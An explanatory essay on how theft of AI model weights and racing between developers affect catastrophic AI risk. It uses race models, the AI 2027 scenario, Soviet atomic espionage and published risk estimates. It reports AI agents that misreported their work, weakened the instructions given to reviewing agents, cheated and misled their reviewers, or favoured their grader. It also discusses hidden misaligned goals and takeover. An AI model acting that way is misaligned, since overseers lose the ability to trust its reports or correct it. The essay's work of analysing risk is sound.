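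Others think finished models are less well aligned than this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that played down problems in their own work. When an agent started other agents to review its work, it sometimes gave them instructions that made the review less critical. Some agents' reports convinced reviewers that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. A stolen copy would have the same habits, and the thief might not know to check for them.

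A stolen model would probably keep most of its good behaviour if the thief used it for ordinary work, as the developer's customers do. But a thief who wants help with something the model refuses to do has a reason to train that behaviour away. The model might still obey the thief after that, so the danger would be misuse more than loss of control.

The outcome is least certain if the thief trains the model further to make it more capable. In the Anthropic experiments, good behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was meant to make the model harmless. In OpenAI's experiment, the effects of the documents faded after reasoning training, and in the o3 experiment the model sided with its grader more as capability training went on. A thief in a race would be especially likely to train the model this way to stay ahead.

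Whether the stolen model is safer than a home-made one also depends on how capable each is. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. If a developer at that level stole the best American model, it would have a model with better alignment training, but also a more capable one that could do more harm if that training failed.

### Whether alignment work is becoming cheap

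Companies in a race would lose little by doing alignment work if it took days instead of months, and a thief could use the same methods to repair an unfinished model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason to expect that alignment work could become this fast. In its experiments, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked at once on each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

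The best methods reduced all ten faults, even on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150. However, the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

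In a further experiment, more relevant to stolen or rushed systems, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent produced 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. A thief with an unfinished model and a good AI agent might therefore recover much of the measured good behaviour within days, if they chose to.

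But the agents could only work on faults that somebody had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning, and they note that the training may have damaged abilities they did not measure. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. The researchers caught and excluded these attempts, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

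Deciding which alignment research is worth doing may be harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance, although both were among the best models at other work.

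With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 also reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. The task was hard for humans too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with one another, and it reached 77% only after the discussions and after Baig and colleagues had removed the less certain and closer judgments. Training an AI to judge alignment research is hard when the experts disagree about the right answers.

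If AI does more of this research, its mistakes may also be hard to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Some important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success, so people and other AI systems may both miss a systematic error. If a company's AI researchers find no way to align the next model, the company knows it has a problem and can hold the model back. If they produce a convincing but mistaken argument that the model is safe, the company will probably go ahead, and a close rival gives it less time to find the mistake.

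## How theft changes a race

Theft of a model can shorten the lead that a careful developer depends on and bring a less careful competitor into the race. Fear of theft can also make developers hastier and more secretive, while good protection against theft can make winning the race more valuable.

### A smaller lead

A developer that is well ahead can spend part of its lead on alignment work. Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race in which, when every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. They did not consider theft, so applying their rule to it goes beyond what they showed.

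Suppose enmity is 1, meaning each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A leader with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If a rival steals enough to halve the lead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

| Enmity | Lead before theft | Lead after theft | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
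| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

The same theft reduces safety more when enmity is 0.5, because the leader was more careful before the theft and so has more safety to give up. If the lead is very large, a theft can leave safety unchanged.

The rule assumes that the leader notices the theft. If the leader doesn't notice and enmity is 1, it keeps its safety level at 0.4. The thief is now only 0.2 behind and can overtake the leader by cutting its safety level to just under 0.2. With these numbers, the risk is again about 80%, but the thief wins.

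Nobody knows how to convert months of lead into the model's units, so the percentages show only the direction of the effect. There is better evidence that spying can narrow a technological gap. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without this espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German frontier. Chinese AI developers are close to the American frontier, and the weights of a leading model would be unusually valuable to steal. But the spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research, so a thief may gain quickly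 but progress more slowly later.

### A competitor who may be less careful

A developer too far behind to compete might rejoin the race with a copy of the leader's model. This matters most if the model can do AI research, because the thief can then use it to train a successor. AI safety researchers have discussed a scenario of this kind, with roughly these assumptions:

- The leader has an AI that can automate about 90% of AI research. At full speed, it needs four months to train a much better model and another four to train a superintelligent one, far more capable than any human.
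- A rival has a fifth as much computing power, so each of the two steps would take it 20 months.
- Without theft, the rival would need about 18 months to build a model as good as the leader's. With the stolen weights, it can start on the two steps immediately.

On these figures the leader would still finish 32 months before the thief. The danger comes from uncertainty, because the leader thinks the thief might need only five months for each step, or ten in all. The leader could then add only two months of safety work before the thief caught up. If the rival first had to build its own model, which would take at least a year, the leader could add 14 months. If the leader's own steps took eight months each, it could lose to a fast thief even without pausing. The two sides would also have less time to negotiate, and in this scenario neither can check whether the other keeps a promise to spend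 half its computing power on safety.

The main objection is that a thief without enough chips could run the model but not train a successor quickly. In *AI 2027*, for example, Russia routinely steals secrets from American AI companies but gets little use from them because it has no major AGI project.

How much a chip shortage would slow the thief depends on how closely research speed follows computing power. The scenario above assumes that a fifth of the computing power means a fifth of the speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace. Under Gan's assumption, the thief would work at about 45% of the leader's speed and finish both steps in 18 months instead of 40, cutting the leader's expected margin from 32 months to 10. A stolen AI researcher might also find ways to train models with fewer chips. The objection therefore applies strongly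 to a small criminal group but less to a large state that already has data centres.

A government that steals a model because it is afraid of losing probably cares a great deal about speed, and it would start without the leader's monitoring or knowledge of the model's faults. Even a thief as careful as the leader adds another system that could cause a disaster. In one version of Gan's model, each lab may slow down when another joins, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

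### Haste and secrecy before any theft

Fear of theft can change what developers do even if nobody steals anything. A company that expects a rival to copy its best model within months has a reason to use the model while the company is still ahead. This follows from the incentives, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this motive from the ordinary pressure to release first.

The effect on openness is easier to see. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, for example, may have protected its lead, but they made it harder for outsiders to judge how close the company was to automating its research.

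More secrecy of this kind seems likely. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* criticised AI companies for measuring their security against "random tech startups" rather than national defence projects. Defence projects get much less outside scrutiny than technology companies. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, even though keeping capabilities private lowers the risk in some of their cases.

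Secrecy can also alert a rival to the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing much about nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, lists this among the ways Moscow learned of the American bomb programme. AI researchers could give a similar signal if they stopped publishing.

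Heavy security did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Security staff listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spies there, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). Manhattan Project security did better against Germany and Japan, whose spies never got in. An AI company that closes itself to outsiders may therefore stop some thieves but miss the most capable one, and it loses outside scrutiny in either case.

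### Why better security could encourage racing

If rivals can copy a finished system within weeks, winning a race is little better than losing it. Good security lets the winner keep its advantage, which gives developers more reason to race. People who raise this point do not necessarily want weaker security, but they see the added incentive to race as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of security.

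Theft would make a month's head start less valuable to a racing lab, and better security would make it more valuable again. Gan's model does not include theft, but it gives some idea of how large the loss in value could be.

| Value of a month's head start | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
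| Usual value | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the usual value | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

This comparison is too kind to theft, because it counts the smaller prize but leaves out the thief as an additional competitor.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability. The labs would then be working from the same frontier, so none could improve its chance of winning by going faster.

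Publication would also change what a lab gains from slowing down alone. If three labs share everything, one lab's delay slows the whole industry by a third as much as a common delay would, so the drawback of waiting shrinks along with the benefit. Each lab then has the same reason to slow down as it would under a common rule, so they all slow to the pace that rule would set.

Theft is a poor substitute for publication as a way to make a race safer, even though it also forces the leader to share. The leader keeps its head start until the thief succeeds, and Gan notes that even a delay in publishing would restore part of the contest. A thief who takes one model does not get the developer's later research, so the developer can still gain by speeding up that private work. The thief can also get ahead by combining what it learns from the developer with its own discoveries, which it keeps secret.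 Gan's result also assumes that all the labs have the same safety knowledge, which weights alone do not provide, and it leaves out foreign rivals, who are the thieves people worry about most.

Another argument for theft is that it could calm rivals by showing them what the other side has. Two equally advanced countries might each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead, and both would speed up for no good reason. Spies could correct the mistake. But a spy who steals a model to assess it also acquires a tool for building the next one, whereas an inspector can count a rival's missiles without acquiring any. Inspections that did not hand over the weights would provide much of the same reassurance and be less dangerous.

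The timing of security also matters. A developer that secures its models before any are stolen keeps its lead and can use it for safety work. If the developer waits until after a theft, it has already lost much of that lead, and its later models are secure enough to make racing worthwhile. The argument that security encourages racing is therefore strongest when security comes after a theft.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

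Security comes too late in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The invented American company OpenBrain begins 2027 about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan |
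| May 2027 | The US government requires security clearances at OpenBrain. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. One spy remains |
| August 2027 | DeepCent is two months behind but moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China shows interest in an arms control treaty, and its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere |
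| Later in 2027 | OpenBrain finds frightening but inconclusive evidence that its latest AI is misaligned, and has to decide whether to slow down |

The summary of AI 2027 concludes that the theft "worsens competitive pressures" by reducing the American lead. The scenario also illustrates how security can reduce caution inside a company, since the people most likely to object are among those who lose access. British government testers also learn nothing about the new models, because OpenBrain had promised to share models before deployment and counts only public releases as deployment.

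*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, predicts that the theft will prompt a security effort that takes about 12 months to protect weights against the most capable states. By then, superintelligence already exists in the scenario. The number of OpenBrain employees with access to its newest secrets falls from about 2,000 to 200, and then to about 100. DeepCent also becomes more secretive once it has nearly caught up, because it has discoveries worth hiding and fears sabotage. As a result, outsiders can no longer see what either project is doing.

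The stolen model gives DeepCent a large one-time gain but does not let it keep up indefinitely. By August, DeepCent's AIs speed up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain, and tighter American chip controls are likely to widen the gap. This supports the objection about scarce computing power, but only over a longer period, because DeepCent is still just a few months behind when OpenBrain makes its decision.

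The scenario can't show that the theft causes the race, because its events are invented and it includes no version without a theft. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain slows down even after the theft. Theft may also have a different effect when several companies are close together. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors when a Chinese company more than six months behind steals Agent-2. OpenBrain has little lead to lose, so the theft's main effect is to add another strong competitor. This version is probably closer to the real situation, with three American companies near the frontier at the end of 2026.

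### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a state using theft to advance in a technology race. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The United States tested that design in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a nearly identical one in August 1949.

OSTI estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months in building an atomic bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about a book by the historian David Holloway, reports that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On OSTI's estimate, spying shortened the American monopoly by 20% to 27%. If the Soviet test would otherwise have come in mid-1952, the reduction was about 40%. These are large effects, though the Soviet Union would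 have caught up anyway.

Information alone did not make the Soviet Union race to build an atomic bomb. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the leadership did nothing. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin did not order a crash programme until two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. By analogy, a public demonstration of a powerful AI might do more to start a race than a secret theft.

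The Soviet Union also needed material and skilled people. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway said that Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly, and that finding uranium was a huge worry. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, said that 100 tons of uranium oxide the Soviets found in Germany saved them a year on their first reactor. That is close to the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or searching for uranium.

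Chips play a role in AI similar to uranium's in nuclear weapons, so this history supports the view that a thief without enough of them would be slow. But it also shows that relying on scarcity is risky. In December 1945, the American general in charge of the Manhattan Project claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Once the Soviet Union made the search a priority, it found as much uranium as it needed. Advanced chips may be harder to replace, since a country has to manufacture them rather than mine them.

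The comparison with Soviet atomic espionage probably understates how much time a thief could save with stolen weights. Soviet spies stole designs, but engineers still had to build the reactors and plants, and they had to shut one down for a year. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his ideas came from, so he passed on stolen results as suggestions for research. Stealing a bomb design is more like stealing a training method than stealing a model. Someone with the weights and enough chips can run the model at once, and if it can do AI research, it can help design its successor, which a bomb design could not do.

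The Soviet case is also a poor test of whether theft makes the leader less careful. The United States had built and used its bomb before the Soviet Union caught up, so espionage could not have made the Americans rush their first bomb. Espionage did help the Soviet Union test a bomb sooner, and Carnegie Quarterly reports that this test increased American anxiety before the Soviet Union had a significant atomic arsenal. In AI, a theft could happen while the leader is still deciding whether its most dangerous system is safe enough to use.

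## Whether this is a separate risk, and how it compares with others

To conclude that racing or theft could end in catastrophe, one has to accept four premises:

1. Someone can soon build AGI, or take it from whoever builds it.
2. Without enough alignment work, an AGI may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. An AGI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe.
4. Racing or theft makes it more likely that someone will run an AGI without enough alignment work.

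Someone who accepts only the first three has reason to worry about misaligned AI, but no special reason to worry about racing or theft.

### Whether AGI is close

AI progress could stall before anyone reaches AGI. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, for example because developers run short of data or energy. They also think it could continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research there.

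In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for a slower route to superintelligence, Thomas Larsen and his co-authors expect companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo defended short timelines in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He argued that AI has overcome every barrier sceptics named, each within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is that models need far more data than people do, but that this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate the data themselves.

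That record does not guarantee that the next barrier will fall. But even if it held, the delay would only postpone the danger unless people used the time for alignment work or to agree to slow down. Theft affects how many groups have AGI soon after the first one arrives, but not when the first one arrives, because someone has to build a system before anyone can steal it.

### Whether it would have the wrong goals

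Current models mostly behave well after fairly modest training, and AI agents can already repair some measured faults within days. So even a hurried developer might do enough alignment work.

Kokotajlo answers that some failures stay hidden. A capable AI that understood its situation might realise that its goals differed from its developer's and conceal this until it no longer needed to. OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face break-in because people could see what had happened, but a developer cannot learn in the same way from a failure it discovers only when nobody can correct it. Kokotajlo also expects several design changes between today's models and superintelligence. If a developer has to stop and redo its training a few times along the way, a few months will not be enough.

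This reply is hard to test, because a model that concealed its goals well would look the same as an aligned one. The o3 experiments showed that capability training can push a model towards pleasing its grader, but not that the model had a lasting plan to work against people. The premise that an AGI *may* have the wrong goals is therefore well supported, but how likely this is remains a matter of judgment. Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on people.

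### Whether wrong goals could lead to catastrophe

Smaller disasters might alert people in time to prevent a larger one. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Governments can also act quickly. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models for all foreigners.

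However, the warning could come too late. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace top researchers in 2027. If these forecasts are right, the most dangerous period could pass before the first large accident.

Developers might also respond to a warning without slowing down much. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario about several competing companies, an AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Its developer withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. But because a rival is pulling ahead, it then starts using a successor internally, although it cannot rule out that the same fault has become harder to see. In a real case, OpenAI's staff also let a test continue after an alert.

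The objection is strongest against visible, clumsy failures, but it does little to rule out a system that causes no trouble until it can succeed.

### Whether racing or theft makes the omission likelier

Doing less alignment work does not necessarily make a system less aligned. If nobody yet knows which research would help, skipping some alignment work may make very little difference. Also, if a careful company slows down alone, a careless one may take the lead, which could make the first AGI less safe.

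The second point depends on a careless rival racing, so it gives a company a reason to keep up but doesn't show that the race is harmless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country's own choices affect how likely its adversary is to race. The first point is harder to answer because it implies that the harm from haste depends on how productive the skipped work would have been, which nobody has measured.

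A stolen model keeps the training its developer gave it, so theft most clearly leads to skipped alignment work when the thief takes an unfinished model or trains a finished one further.

### A type of harm or a factor that raises the risk

Suppose two developers each build an AGI that hides its goals and later takes control. One spent three years on alignment work and missed the fault, while the other spent three months because a rival was close. The outcome for everyone else is the same in both cases, and it comes about in the same way, when a system with the wrong goals escapes human control.

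Racing therefore makes misalignment more likely, rather than being a separate type of harm, much as drink-driving makes car crashes more likely. Listing a drink-driving death once under crashes and again under drink-driving would count the same death twice, but governments still have good reason to pass laws against drink-driving.

Treating racing as a separate risk from misalignment leads to double counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies race and a 10% chance if they do not. Racing then accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points. Adding "misalignment, 30%" and "racing, 20%" would count those 20 points twice and give a total of 50% instead of 30%.

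But racing and theft also raise risks that don't depend on an AI having the wrong goals. A thief could use an obedient model to build a weapon, and a government that feared losing a race could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* stresses that solving alignment would leave several such dangers in place, including the danger that a group uses an aligned AGI to dominate the world.

Researchers classify racing and theft in different ways:

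| Source | Misaligned AI | Racing | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Rogue AIs", one of four sources of risk | "AI race", another of the four | An example of an organisational risk |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | "Loss of control", one of four core risks | A factor that worsens the core risks | A cause of proliferation, which also worsens them |
| Bengio and colleagues | A type of malfunction | Not a category | Not a category |

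Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, chose four sources of risk that each call for intervention. They describe malicious use as intentional, an AI race as environmental or structural, organisational failures as accidental, and rogue AIs as a problem internal to the technology. Their AI race category is much broader than rushed work in AI labs, and includes autonomous weapons, companies that replace workers with AI, and a kind of natural selection in which the most selfish AIs spread. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts with the harms to avoid and examines what makes them worse. The two approaches are compatible, because one sorts by cause and the other by outcome. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, mixes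 the two in its four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models which of the four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues' list would most likely cause an existential catastrophe. They chose rogue AI in 88% of answers and an AI race in 10%. This is weak evidence that racing matters little, because the models probably repeat what people have written and because the categories overlap. A rogue AI that a company built in a race fits both categories, but the models had to choose one.

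### When haste makes a difference

How much of the danger comes from haste depends on how hard alignment is. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose alignment takes D months of work on average, and the chance of solving it in any given month stays the same until it is solved. The chance that it is still unsolved after t months is then e^(−t/D). Suppose also that a hurried developer works on alignment for 6 months and a careful one for 24 before running their systems, and that running a system with the problem unsolved always leads to catastrophe.

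| Average work needed (invented) | Risk with 24 months of work | Risk with 6 months of work | Added by haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| 4 months | 0.2% | 22% | 22 points |
| 1 year | 14% | 61% | 47 points |
| 5 years | 67% | 90% | 23 points |
| 100 years | 98% | 99.5% | 1.5 points |

Haste does the most damage when alignment is moderately hard. The hurried developer still succeeds if alignment is very easy, and even the unhurried one fails if it is nearly impossible. In this example, the damage peaks when the work takes about 13 months on average.

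Someone unsure how hard alignment is has to average over the possibilities. With equal weight on difficulties of 1 month, 1 year and 100 years, the risk is 53% for the hurried developer and 37% for the careful one. Haste then accounts for about 30% of the hurried developer's risk, and the rest would remain without a race.

The calculation leaves out an important choice. After 24 months, a careful developer might see that it had no solution and decide not to run its system. That decision would prevent a disaster even if alignment were nearly impossible, provided that everyone else held back too. The plan in *AI 2040* allows for this by letting an international pause continue until alignment is solved.

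Gan models what happens when developers can take more time. If safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 82 percentage points higher when labs race than under a common rule. The gap is about 40 points if safety research is twice as productive as in the main version. Harder alignment widens the gap over this range because labs under a common rule can slow down for as long as they need to. The common rule stops helping only when labs learn little or nothing from the extra time.

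Some researchers have estimated how far the risk would fall if developers took more care. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates a 75% chance that a full-speed transition to AI that beats top experts would end in an irreversible AI takeover. With limits based on outside risk assessments, the estimate falls to about 40%. Kokotajlo, in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China adopted the plan in *AI 2040*. These figures fit the view that alignment is moderately hard, but they don't isolate the effect of haste, because both proposals would also change how companies supervise their models and who can check their work.

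### A catastrophe with many possible causes

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that a catastrophe would result from one clear failure. His essay *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes his median scenario for a catastrophe, though not for the future as a whole. In this scenario, developers have learned to align AI well enough to make it extremely useful, but not well enough to trust a superintelligence. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and new training methods leak quickly between them. The step from very useful AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, which gives people time to influence events but puts them under great pressure.

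Several dangers then grow at once:

- A country attacks a rival because it fears falling behind.
- A state or group uses AI to cause mass harm, perhaps with a new pathogen.
- A company becomes too powerful for any government to control.
- A country gains a decisive advantage over all others and seizes power.
- A misaligned AI takes control itself.

Each participant behaves plausibly given its incentives and blames someone else for the race. Small accidents happen often, but none seems bad enough to outweigh the benefits of using AI. Eventually one of the dangers leads to an outcome people cannot reverse.

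Hobbhahn's scenario is a good reason to see a race as more than a cause of misalignment. It also suggests that solving one of these problems would help less than it seems, because another could still cause a disaster in the same tense period. But so many different disasters would fit the scenario that it is hard to disprove. Hobbhahn himself finds it unsatisfying because it does not show which problem people should work on.

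### What the probability estimates mean

Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI range from almost zero to almost certain. The table shows some of the most cited estimates, including several that Gan compares.

| Source | Estimate | What would happen | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, 2026 | 10% by 2100 (5% by 2050) | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
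| The same panel | 2% by 2100 (1% by 2050) | The same | Slow AI progress |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Medians of 5% to 10% | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Depends on the wording of the question |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, 2022 | 25% by 2100 | Misaligned AI takes over | No special conditions |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2025 | 75% | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | A takeoff with almost no safety effort |
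| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | A full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months |

The estimates describe different events, so they are not a ranking from optimists to pessimists. Samotsvety's estimate would include a takeover that left most people alive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's would not. The institute's would include an AI-caused pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity, even though that would not be a takeover and survivors might rebuild without any permanent loss of power.

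The assumptions differ even more. Both 75% figures apply only if companies go through the most dangerous stage of development at high speed or with very little safety work. The AI Futures Project also offered its figure "for the sake of example" and stressed how uncertain it was. As an invented example, suppose someone puts the risk at 75% if there is a full-speed takeoff and 5% otherwise, and thinks such a takeoff has only a 30% chance of happening this century. Their overall estimate is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 5% = 26%, almost the same as Samotsvety's, so two forecasts that look far apart can come from the same beliefs.

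Samotsvety's forecast dates from September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it is mainly useful as a record of what careful forecasters thought then. The researcher survey is three years old, and its main question set no deadline.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. On the survey's main question, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the question before the event, the median was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

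Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the researcher survey framed its questions, which may have raised the risk estimates. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI outperforming humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

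Individual researchers often give higher numbers. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, describes a letter in which Nikola Jurkovic of METR said that, without a deliberate slowdown, the odds of humanity being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 are similar to a coin toss. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%. These people know a great deal about AI, but nobody has a track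 record of predicting such events.

None of these estimates shows how much racing or theft adds to the risk. The institute's figures come closest, at 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. But AI in the rapid case matches or surpasses the best humans, while in the slow case it is only a capable assistant, so the gap reflects more powerful AI as well as less time to prepare for it.

### How other dangers compare

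The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The remainder covers nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes, for which there are no separate figures.

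Even that split is uncertain. Some forecasters argued that AI will become so involved in everything that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If an AI system misreads a radar signal and a nuclear war follows, people will disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

The table below compares the dangers using the same five criteria. Apart from the percentages, the entries are rough judgments.

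| Danger | Likelihood | Severity | Reversibility | Warning | How a remedy could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI from a rushed or stolen project | Part of the 10% for AI | Up to extinction | None if the AI gains lasting control | Perhaps none, if the AI hides its goals | Better security makes winning a race more valuable |
| Deliberate misuse, such as an engineered pandemic | No separate figure | Up to a large share of humanity, possibly extinction | Survivors could rebuild | Little before an attack | Keeping AI in few hands concentrates power |
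| Seizure of power with AI | No separate figure | Permanent disempowerment, perhaps with few deaths | Very hard if AI replaces the soldiers and officials a ruler needs | Some, unless the plan stays inside one organisation | Spreading AI widely helps attackers |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No separate figure | Permanent disempowerment | Easy early, hard later | Years, but with no obvious moment to act | A country that limits automation alone may fall behind |
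| Conflict among AI systems | No separate figure | From local damage to catastrophe | Depends on whether people keep control | Little, if the AIs deal in secret | AIs that check one another may also conspire |
| Great-power war | Part of the 15% for all causes | Millions of deaths, or far more with nuclear weapons | Usually possible over decades | Often months of tension | Threats of sabotage can escalate |
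| Nuclear war | Part of the 15% | Possibly more than 10% of humanity | Slow and incomplete | Days of crisis, then minutes | Automated defences react faster but can escalate by accident |
| Natural pandemic | Part of the 15% | Usually far below 10% of humanity | Societies have recovered before | Weeks or months | Research on pathogens can help people make weapons |

A single malicious group is enough for misuse, but a group can seize power only if it already controls a very strong system. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could give such groups the skill they lack. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and warn that AI assistants could multiply that number. Theft adds to this danger even when the stolen model is perfectly obedient.

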